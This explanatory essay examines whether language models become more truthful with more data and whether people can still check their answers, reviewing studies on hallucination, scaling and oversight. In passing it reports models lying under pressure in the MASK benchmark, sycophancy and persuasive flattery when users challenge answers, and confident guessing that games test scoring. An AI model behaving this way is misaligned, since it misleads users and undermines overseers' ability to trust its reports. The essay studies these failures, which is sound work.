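# Can AI Be Made Reliably Truthful as It Learns More, and Can People Still Check Its Answers?

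## What it means for an AI to be truthful, and for a person to check it

In AI research, truthfulness is the degree to which an AI system's statements are true. The systems studied are mostly language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text in reply to what a user types. People ask them questions about medicine, law, history and mathematics that they used to take to a doctor, a reference book or a colleague. This raises the questions of whether more and better training data makes a model's answers more trustworthy, and how a reader, especially one with no training in the subject, can decide whether to believe them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) expected the reader's task to get harder as the systems improved. Their extreme example was a hunter-gatherer trying to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

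### How a language model comes by its facts

Most of a model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can recall without looking anything up, comes from pretraining. Developers have the model predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. The model picks up facts as a by-product, because it predicts the end of "The capital of France is" better if its parameters somehow encode Paris. The parameters encode a fact strongly if the text repeats it thousands of times, but weakly or not at all if it belongs to the long tail, the very many facts that each get only a rare mention. The procedure also favours the likely continuation whether or not it is true. GPT-3, a model from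 2020, would state that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which Evans and colleagues attribute to its imitating common human misconceptions.

Developers then train the model on feedback. People, or programs standing in for them, score the model's answers, and developers adjust its parameters so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. This can make the model more truthful, provided the scorer can recognise truth. A scorer who can't will reward whatever looks right, and one likely result is sycophancy, which means shaping answers to please the user.

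Retrieval happens after training, when the model answers a question. Software searches the web or a set of documents, and the model uses what it finds to write the answer. The model's parameters don't change. Retrieval helps with recent and rare facts, but the answer inherits any mistakes in the documents, and the model can misread them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that retrieval has made answers more accurate but not fully reliable.

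### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and calibration

Suppose a clerk asks an AI model for the opening years of ten local bridges. The model has learned the right year for six, a wrong year for a seventh (from a misprint on a local history site) and no year for the other three. It gives years for the first seven, saying each time that it is about 85% sure. For the other three it answers "I don't know", which is called abstention.

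Accuracy is the share of all questions that get a right answer, which here is 6 in 10. Truthfulness is the share of the assistant's statements that are true, which is six of seven, or 86%. Honesty is the match between what a system states and what it internally represents as true. The assistant is fully honest, because even its wrong statement about the misprinted bridge matched what it internally represented as true. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The assistant's calibration is very good, since it stated 85% confidence and 86% of its answers were right.

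If the model instead guesses at the last three bridges in the same assured tone and gets one right, its accuracy rises to 7 in 10 but its truthfulness drops from 86% to 70%. Its calibration gets worse, and so does its honesty, because it states three years that it doesn't represent as true. The two wrong guesses are hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact (some papers call them "confabulations"). A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer this second assistant, and guessing raises the expected score on any test that gives credit for right answers and takes nothing off for wrong ones.

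Or suppose that the clerk mentions hoping that Mill Bridge is older than 1900, and the model writes 1898 even though its stored year is the correct 1911. More data about bridges would not have prevented that. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured falsehoods of this kind. They first asked each model about a fact in a setting that gave it a reason to state something false, then asked about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model took to be true. A statement that contradicted the neutral answer counted as a lie. None of the leading models with detailed results was plainly honest in more than 46% of the 1,500 examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate in their neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These were models of early 2025, and the examples were built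 to elicit lies, so the 46% is weak evidence about everyday questions.

Evans and colleagues argued for aiming at truthfulness rather than honesty, because an outsider can compare a statement with the world without first settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also pointed out that if training rewards a falsehood and punishes only dishonesty, a system can earn the reward and avoid the punishment by coming to believe the falsehood. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges a practical difficulty with honesty, which has no working definition where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true.

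Truthfulness in this sense does not cover omissions, so a clinical note can be true in every sentence and still leave out the patient's allergy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of clinical notes drafted by AI in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

### The optimistic argument and the worried one

The case for expecting better data to bring more trustworthy answers runs as follows.

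1. A model gives a wrong answer mainly where its training data had a gap or a mistake.
2. More data fills gaps, and better data removes mistakes.
3. So a model with more and better data gives a smaller share of wrong answers.
4. A person who accepts an answer runs a risk no greater than that share.
5. So people have more reason to trust the answers.

The worried argument starts from the person.

1. A person catches a wrong answer by comparing it with something she knows, or can look up and follow.
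2. As models improve, more of their answers lie beyond what she knows or can follow.
3. So she catches a smaller share of the wrong ones.
4. She still has to accept or reject, so she goes by what she can see: the system's reputation and the style of the answer.
5. Reputation and style are much the same for a system's wrong answers as for its right ones, so the wrong ones get through.

The optimistic argument depends mainly on the claim that errors come from gaps and mistakes in the data. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) supports the part about gaps with the hypothesis that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. If so, filling gaps should help more than correcting mistakes. But a gap alone doesn't explain a false answer, because the model could have abstained. The argument also assumes that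 the questions stay the same, whereas people given a better model may well ask harder ones.

Checking an answer often takes far less knowledge than producing it, and the worried argument is weakest where it assumes the two take about the same. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation, or open a link to see whether a quotation is there. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on human-factors research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when verifying the output was easy compared with solving the task alone; in other research, explanations increased it. Relying on a system's track record is also reasonable. If it has been right 95 times in 100 on questions of the same kind, believing it is the best bet on any single answer.

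Nothing stops both arguments from being right, since one concerns how often the system errs and the other how often the person notices.

### The catch rate and the residual error

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, on the assumption that it answers every question, so that 1 − *a* is the share of wrong answers. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects. If the checker never rejects a right answer, she accepts all of *a*, plus the wrong answers that she misses. The residual error is the share of wrong answers among those she has accepted:

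$$\text{residual error} = \frac{(1-a)(1-d)}{a + (1-a)(1-d)}$$

If a system with *a* = 0.75 gives 100 answers, 25 are wrong. A checker with *d* = 0.6 catches 15 of these and misses 10. She accepts 85 answers in total, so the residual error is 10/85, or 11.8%. With a better system (*a* = 0.95) and a much weaker checker (*d* = 0.1), 5 answers are wrong, and on average she misses 4.5 of them and accepts 99.5 answers in total. The residual error is then 4.5%.

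So answers can become more trustworthy on average while people get much worse at checking them. Here the person's catch rate fell by five sixths, and she is still better off. With *a* = 0.95, the residual error can't exceed 5% even if she checks nothing, which supports the optimists. But her checking used to cut the error from 25% to 11.8%, and now it cuts it only from 5% to 4.5%. Nearly all of her protection comes from the system's accuracy, and she misses nine in ten of the errors it still makes. If accuracy slips back to 0.75, say because she has moved to a subject that the model handles badly, and her catch rate stays at 0.1, the residual error is 23%, about twice what it was originally, and she has little chance of noticing. Missed errors per hundred questions fell from 10 to 4.5, so if she asks more than about 2.2 times as many questions as before, she ends up with more false beliefs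 in total.

The assumption that right answers always pass is a simplification. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate sample, it flagged 316 passages as mistaken, of which human reviewers confirmed 263, leaving 53 false alarms. In the first example above, if the checker also rejected one right answer in ten, the residual error would rise from 11.8% to 12.9%.

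### Three ways for checking to fail

The answer can simply be too hard. The usual illustration is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology that David Rein and colleagues designed so that a web search would not give the answers away. On the figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from a firm that tests models, PhD experts get 65% right, and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. General skill plus the whole web was worth nine points over chance, against forty for expertise. (The page attaches both figures to "Diamond", a subset of 198 questions. But Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes that subset as questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one in three non-experts did, so the figures probably belong to the wider set.)

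Models' scores on this test rose from the lay level to well above the experts' in about three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Claude 2 at 35% in July 2023 and Grok 4 at 87% in July 2025. By October 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' page was 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a different test on newer models that were out by late November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

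GPQA measures how well people and models answer questions, which is a different task from checking answers. One way to check is to work the question oneself and reject the model's answer if the two differ. Suppose the model gets 96 of 100 questions right, and people's wrong choices fall evenly across the three wrong options, independently of the model's. By a rough calculation, a non-expert who is right 34% of the time would reject about 66 answers, of which only three would be wrong. Even an expert who is right 65% of the time would reject 37 to catch three or four errors. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. At that score, about 80% of the same expert's rejections would have been real errors, compared with fewer than one in ten now. A sensible person in that position stops treating her own disagreement as evidence that the model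 is wrong, and then she catches almost no errors.

There can also be too many answers to check, even if each one is easy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts for exactly as long as checking saves time on average. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking then saves time as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, the share of drafts with a missed error stays at about 0.85% however good the model is. In the terms used here, (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) is constant, so the worker catches about 92% of errors when one draft in ten is wrong and about 58% when one in fifty is. A falling catch rate therefore needn't be a sign of laziness, and a better model may save time without reducing the number of missed errors.

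That worker knows the true error rate. A worker who overestimates the model's accuracy finishes sooner but misses more errors. Showing with 95% confidence that a model errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

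Rarity makes things worse, because people systematically misjudge rare cases, a bias psychologists call the prevalence effect. Adding more checkers may not help much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who all see the same low rate of positives can start making the same mistakes, which averaging their verdicts won't remove.

Finally, the checker can depend on the system she is checking. The simplest case is a user who doubts an answer and asks the model about it. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed to be wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion. Dependence can also develop more slowly, as people lose the skill to check. The World Economic Forum piece argues that people stay competent to oversee a task by practising it, and that AI now does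 the work that gave them practice. It is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any such decline among users of AI. Its best evidence comes from flight simulators, where pilots made errors around 55% of the time when an automated aid was wrong or silent, although the information they needed was available to check.

The obvious remedy is to have other AI systems help the checker, which Evans and colleagues listed as a possible strategy in 2021. This is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker judge evaluate a more capable system. But it brings the dependence back in a new form, because a helper helps catch only the errors that it doesn't share with the system under review.

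## Model size, training data and remembered facts: a test on scholarly references

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that a model makes errors mainly where its training data had a gap or a mistake. Scholarly references are a good way to test the part about gaps. A reference contains a few facts (title, authors, year, journal) that anyone can look up, and the number of papers on a topic roughly indicates how much text about it was in a model's training data.

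Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models to list ten references from memory on each of 24 topics. The topics range from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. The prompt asked for the list without commentary, so a model that followed it could not mark a reference as doubtful. The experiment therefore measures stored knowledge under pressure to answer, and can't show how honest or well calibrated the models are.

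### The scoring, and the lead author's stake in it

A service called SourceVerify looked up each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and registries of digital identifiers, and compared the details field by field. A matching field counts +1, a partial match 0.5 or 0.75, a field the service can't confirm 0, and a contradicted field −1. The title and the identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal 0.15 each. The score excludes fields that the model omitted, and a negative total counts as zero.

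Suppose a model gives the right title, authors and year for a real paper, but gives the wrong journal and no identifier. The reference's authenticity score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. A language model, Kimi K2, then rated the paper's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (irrelevant). Quality is authenticity times relevance, so if this paper is partly relevant, the reference scores 0.30.

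Four human reviewers rated 288 of the references, and SourceVerify agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. It never accepted a fake reference as real. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that it failed to confirm, each of which the model had cited with at least one wrong detail, so the authenticity scores are, if anything, slightly too low. The relevance scores are less reliable. Kimi K2, which assigned them, was itself one of the 38 models, and it agreed only modestly with two human raters on the three-level scale (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, it never rated a paper relevant that a human had rated irrelevant.

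Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, which he declares in the paper. His four co-authors rated the references without him, but they are not outsiders, and Smith designed the study, ran the checks and did the main analysis. His financial interest gives him a reason to overstate how accurate the checker is. It's harder to see how that interest would produce a relation between model size, topic and recall, and anyone can redo the analysis for the open models, whose checked references are public.

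### The fitted law

For the main analysis, Smith and colleagues kept 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word. These came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The formula that they fitted to the 384 combinations of model and topic is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

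Here *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and *P* is the number of parameters in billions. *P* must be in billions because, with the raw count, the formula would give even the smallest model a value of practically 1.0 on every topic. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works. The first term is 1.48 × 2.61 = 3.86 and the second is 0.46 × 6.09 = 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 leaves 1.47, and σ(1.47) is 0.81. For rural school dropout the second term shrinks to 0.69, the sum is −0.64, and the predicted quality is 0.35. The same calculation gives these values for smaller models and for a topic in between:

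| Topic | Works | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout | 10,283 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Doubling the size of the model adds at most about 11 points on a 100-point scale, while doubling the literature on the topic adds at most about 3.5. So a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth of the literature.

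*S* is a poor proxy for what a developer can change, so its small effect is only weak evidence that more data won't improve recall. When a topic has twice as many papers, a model also has twice as many to remember, and the extra papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The formula also leaves out differences in training between models of the same size, and these are large. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, whereas Qwen3 8B (with its step-by-step reasoning switched off) scored 0.05. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, well below the 0.61 of the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help either. It raised the score of Qwen3 8B to 0.11 but lowered the scores of Qwen3 14B and 32B.

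The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the topic adds 18%. The authors calculated their standard errors as if the 384 results were independent. They aren't, because each model and each topic appears many times, so the coefficients are less certain than they look.

### The signal-and-noise idea

Smith and colleagues based this formula on an idea about how models store facts. A model holds far more facts than its internal space has dimensions, so the facts have to share dimensions, which is called superposition. Each fact corresponds to a direction in the space. If the directions are close to random, any two overlap by about 1/√*N* in a space of *N* dimensions, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. When the model retrieves one fact, it therefore also picks up a little of many others. This interference is the noise, and it is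 lower in larger models because they have more dimensions. The signal is how strongly training has imprinted the fact, and it grows with the number of times the fact came up. The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the noise.

The formula also depends on how frequency varies between facts. A few facts are very common and most are rare. In OpenAlex, the frequency of the *k*-th most common concept is roughly proportional to *k*^−1.23. The noise level sets a cutoff in this ranking, and the model recalls the facts above it. Smith and colleagues assume that signal strength is a power of a fact's frequency, that frequency is a power of *S*, and that the usable number of dimensions is a power of *P*. The recalled share of facts is therefore a power of *P* times a power of *S*. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the logistic function keeps the result between 0 and 1.

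The data don't prove any of this, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that they do. The fit yields only the combined coefficients, so it can't test the assumptions separately. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function for convenience, and a straight line in the two logarithms explains almost as much of the variation (57% instead of 60%).

The evidence is better for the general idea that frequency matters. For 37 of the 38 models, quality was higher on topics with more literature. Among the references that models got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B but only 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled more of the less-cited work. The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B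 used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

### The rarest topic and the largest model

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues left it out when fitting their formula because its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each word. The formula predicts scores of 0.91 and 0.56 for it. The researchers calculate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take roughly 50 trillion parameters, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, a difference too large to be explained by rounding. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both extrapolate some 80 to 120 times beyond the largest model in the fit, which had 405 billion parameters.

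The 0.43 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on at most ten references. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality and the size of the literature was 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to a ceiling, since the scores of a model that is nearly always right can't vary much. That's plausible, but rarity still made no visible difference to the best model in the study over most of the range. And a low quality score needn't mean false references. Only 32 works in OpenAlex match the topic. A model that listed ten real papers on school dropout in general, with every detail correct and each paper rated partly relevant, would score 0.5.

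The study is also correlational. It did not vary the training data, which tend to improve along with size from one generation of models to the next. References are an unusual kind of fact because they have a fixed format and may well be overrepresented in the training text. All the prompts were in English, and most other languages have far less text to learn from.

### Adding facts to a model of fixed size

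An older experiment did control the data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch at Google DeepMind only on facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, so all were singleton facts. The researchers then gave the model a subject and a relation, and counted its completion as a hallucination if the resulting fact was not in the training data. The models had at most 1.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

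With the same training data, larger models that trained for longer made fewer errors, as the law for references would suggest. But getting the error rate down to 5% on facts in the training data required a model about ten times larger than the size then considered the best use of computing power. It also required at least 20 passes through the data, when developers usually made one or a few. That much repetition tended to make the models worse at guessing facts that weren't in the data, which they got wrong at least half the time anyway.

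When Hron and colleagues trained a model of the same size on ten times as many facts, with the same number of passes, its error rate rose.

This matters for the optimistic argument because "more data" can mean more mentions of the same fact, which help a model remember it, or more facts, which fill gaps but also compete for the same parameters. If the model doesn't grow with the number of facts, it recalls a smaller share of them. Ordinary training text probably hides this effect because it repeats so much, as Hron and colleagues suggest. On the whole, I read the two studies together as support for the premise that data fill gaps, provided that the model is large enough and the facts come up often enough.

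### Wrong details, and things that don't exist

A model may identify a subject correctly and still get its details wrong, because text about the subject mentions some details much less often than others. For *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew random entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked 25 models from 2024 and 2025 for a 200-word overview of each, including three particular details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. When they attempted an answer, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to describe the right subject 55% of the time, and the larger commercial models 12%. The difference was smaller for details. In answers about the right subject, the smaller models got about 52% of the details wrong and the larger ones 27%.

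The larger models cut misidentified subjects by nearly four fifths but wrong details by only about half. Roughly 40% of their answers had exactly one of the three details wrong. Some of these errors are omissions, because the test counts a missing detail as wrong. The test's automatic fact check also agreed with human judges only 88% of the time. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the signal-and-noise idea, since only a small part of what people write about Robin Williams mentions his children.

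The law gives no value for something that doesn't exist, because *S* is then zero and zero has no logarithm. A model asked about such a thing should recognise that it doesn't exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 openly available models on 270 programming requests, most of which were impossible to fulfil as stated. Some asked for something theoretically impossible, such as a program that breaks a proven mathematical limit. Others named a plausible-sounding software package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry) that had never existed.

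When asked for something theoretically impossible, models with up to 7 billion parameters produced baseless code 84% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 32% of the time. For invented JavaScript and Rust packages, the rate fell from 100% to 85%, which was not a statistically significant decline. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion parameters, went along with all 22 of these requests. MiniMax-M3 did best among the large models, going along with half of them. The researchers ran the models with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which may have worsened their results. If so, the effect of size alone would be even smaller than these figures show.

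A likely reason for the contrast is that textbooks discuss famous impossibilities, so a larger model can recall that a task is impossible. But hardly anyone writes down that a particular package doesn't exist, and the supply of unused names is endless, so more data can't fill that gap. The model would have to infer from its own lack of knowledge that something is wrong, and then say so. Models did this mostly when the name looked odd. They treated a misspelled real package as genuine only 14% of the time, but a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time.

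Ignorance is only part of the explanation. The requests assumed that the package existed, and the models may have gone along with the user. The wording of the request also made a difference. Models wrote baseless code for 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation and 43% of requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language. The models could have been much more cautious, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that they could have fulfilled. A program that looks up each name in the registry would catch the invented packages, much as retrieval can help with rare facts.

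### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A model writes its answer one word at a time and builds on what it has already written, so one false claim can lead to another. This effect is known as snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that errors snowball faster in larger models and concludes that these models are less reliable, but the paper's own numbers don't support that conclusion as it stands.

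Chakrabarti had 11 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters write long answers, and had Claude check each claim, usually by searching the web. In biographies by the smallest Qwen3 model, 97% of claims were unsupported at the start of the answer, and this rate had risen by a relative 1.6% by the end. For the largest Qwen3 model, the rate started at 13.8% and rose by a relative 230%. The final rates were therefore about 99% for the small model and 45% for the large one. The large model had a much lower rate throughout, and its relative increase was so big mainly because it started low, whereas a rate of 97% can barely rise.

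The same thing happens from one claim to the next. After an unsupported claim, the next was unsupported 95% of the time for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 65% of the time for the one with 8 billion. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% and 23% of the time, respectively. The larger model made fewer errors in both cases, but it was 2.9 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.3 times for the smaller model.

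The claim still has some support. On a second set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rose over the course of an answer by about 9 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 17 for the largest (the model with 4 billion parameters did worst, at 23). The end of a long answer therefore deserves less trust than the beginning. Chakrabarti also tried damping the most extreme disagreements where a model's word probabilities diverged sharply from a stronger model's, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that many later errors come from how a model chooses its words and not from missing knowledge. But the method uses the stronger model's probabilities at every such step, so it may also bring in some of that model's knowledge.

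### Finding the errors that remain

Hron and colleagues also asked whether software could spot the errors their models still made. For each model, they trained detectors on examples of its right and wrong completions. The larger the model, the worse its detectors did, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Hron and colleagues concluded that the remaining errors of larger models are harder to detect.

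The measure depends on how common errors are, although they write that it doesn't. When errors are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's warnings is correct, as with the expert who checks answers to GPQA. Suppose a detector finds 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 94% of its warnings are correct, but if one in twenty is wrong, only 46% are. The larger models made fewer errors, so some unknown part of the decline comes simply from errors being rarer.

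Chakrabarti's results point to a different problem with one common detector, which has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The theory is that a model making things up will be inconsistent. But the detector's readings were about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in an answer. Once a model has made a false claim, it tends to continue consistently with it.

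These detectors are programs, and none of the experiments tested whether people could spot the errors. The references do give some idea of the errors a person would have to spot. Of the Llama 3.1 8B references that were not fully verified, 60% had no confirmed counterpart. For the version with 405 billion parameters this was 46%, and the rest were real papers with a wrong detail or cases that SourceVerify couldn't settle. A reader who searches for an invented title usually finds nothing, which is a clear warning. If the paper is real but the year or a co-author is wrong, the search succeeds, and she notices the mistake only if she compares the details.

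## Why error-free training data would not end errors: the 2025 proof

In the test on references, models recalled more as they grew, and they did better on topics with more literature. But in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, a base model will still make some errors however large it is, even if its training text contains none. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained on feedback. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech.

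### From judging statements to producing them

The proof links producing statements to judging whether a statement is valid or an error. Any base model can also serve as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and a high probability can be read as "valid". Kalai and colleagues show that if a model makes many mistakes as a judge, it must also produce many errors.

The proof divides plausible statements into valid ones (the set 𝒱) and errors (the set ℰ). The training text comes from a distribution *p* that contains only valid statements. The model has its own distribution *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to statements in ℰ.

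To test the judge, toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from *p*, for which the right verdict is "valid". On tails, pick one of the errors at random, with equal chances. The judge answers "valid" if the model's probability for the statement is above 1/|ℰ|, where |ℰ| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. Its share of wrong verdicts is err<sub>iiv</sub>, where "iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid". The result is

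$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |𝒱| is the number of valid statements, so the second term is small when there are many more erroneous statements than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If *A* is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|ℰ|, then δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, the gap between how often the model produces statements in *A* and how often they occur in the training distribution.

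The first case to check is an error that the judge passes as valid. The model must have given that error a probability above 1/|ℰ|, while the test presents it with probability 1/(2|ℰ|). So each such error adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

The judge can also reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up a share *m* of the training distribution. They add *m*/2 to err<sub>iiv</sub>, since the coin lands heads half the time. The model produces low-probability statements about as often as the training distribution does, to within δ, so it gives them a total probability of at least *m* − δ. Valid statements account for at most |𝒱|/|ℰ| of this, because there are only |𝒱| of them and each gets at most 1/|ℰ|. The rest, at least *m* − |𝒱|/|ℰ| − δ, is the probability of errors.

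A small example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. The only statements in it are about one woman's birthday, which is missing from the model's training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Each has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

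The proof doesn't depend on why the judging goes wrong, and missing facts are only one possible reason. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, V3's errors came from being a poor model for counting letters rather than from a lack of text.

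### Facts that occur only once

Birthdays are what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, because no pattern in other facts would let a model work them out. For these, they derive a bound from something one can count in the training text. Let *N* be the number of training examples, each a question with its answer, and let *S* be the set of questions that the text answers exactly once. The singleton rate is sr = |*S*|/*N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

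$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where *c* is a question and ℰ<sub>*c*</sub> is the set of wrong answers to it. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third allows for luck in which examples end up in the text. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples but only half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about sr, so the bound can't be improved by much.

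The errors that the theorem predicts are on facts the model has never seen, so a model could remember every singleton and still satisfy the theorem. Singletons help estimate how many unseen facts there are, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you draw samples from a source, the share that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next sample will be something new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already connected this estimate with hallucination, but it did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers.

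Suppose that the training text consists of ten statements of birthdays, four about Ada, two about Ben, and one each about Cleo, Dan, Eva and Finn. Four of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 40%. By Turing's estimate, about 40% of further statements from the same source would be about somebody new. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about 40% of their questions will concern a birthday that the model has never seen. A model that always answers will get 364 in 365 of those wrong. Its error rate is then about 39.9%, even if it remembers all six people perfectly. (Ten examples are far too few for the theorem to guarantee this, but the logic is the same.)

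The corpus now doubles to 20 statements. Of the ten new statements, three are about Ada, and there is one each about Ben, Cleo, Dan and four new people, Gus, Hana, Ivo and Jun. Cleo and Dan are no longer singletons, but Eva and Finn still are, and so are the four new people. The number of singletons has risen from four to six, but the rate has fallen from 40% to 30%.

How fast the singleton rate falls depends on the long tail of rarely mentioned facts. If the source mentioned only a fixed list of people, enough text would mention each of them at least twice. But if facts followed the power law that Smith and colleagues found for concepts in OpenAlex, with an exponent of 1.23, and the tail never ended, the singleton rate would be proportional to *N*<sup>−0.19</sup>. By a rough calculation, halving it would then take about 40 times as much text.

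Copying the same ten statements to make 20 would remove every singleton without adding information about anyone new. The theorem doesn't apply to that case, because it assumes the examples are independent draws from the source.

### How a model can escape the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that gives the six birthdays it has seen and abstains on all others. These models don't contradict the theorem, because they have a large δ. In the corpus of ten, the text always gives a date, but the second model abstains on about 40% of questions. Its abstentions are high-probability responses that the training distribution doesn't contain, so δ is about 0.4. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of 0.4 leaves a bound of zero.

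The theorem allows a base model to abstain, but only about as often as its training text does. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model can't both match text that rarely admits ignorance and avoid errors on facts it hasn't seen. Calibration in this sense means matching the training text, whereas the more familiar sense is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that abstains on everything it doesn't know is perfectly calibrated in the familiar sense.

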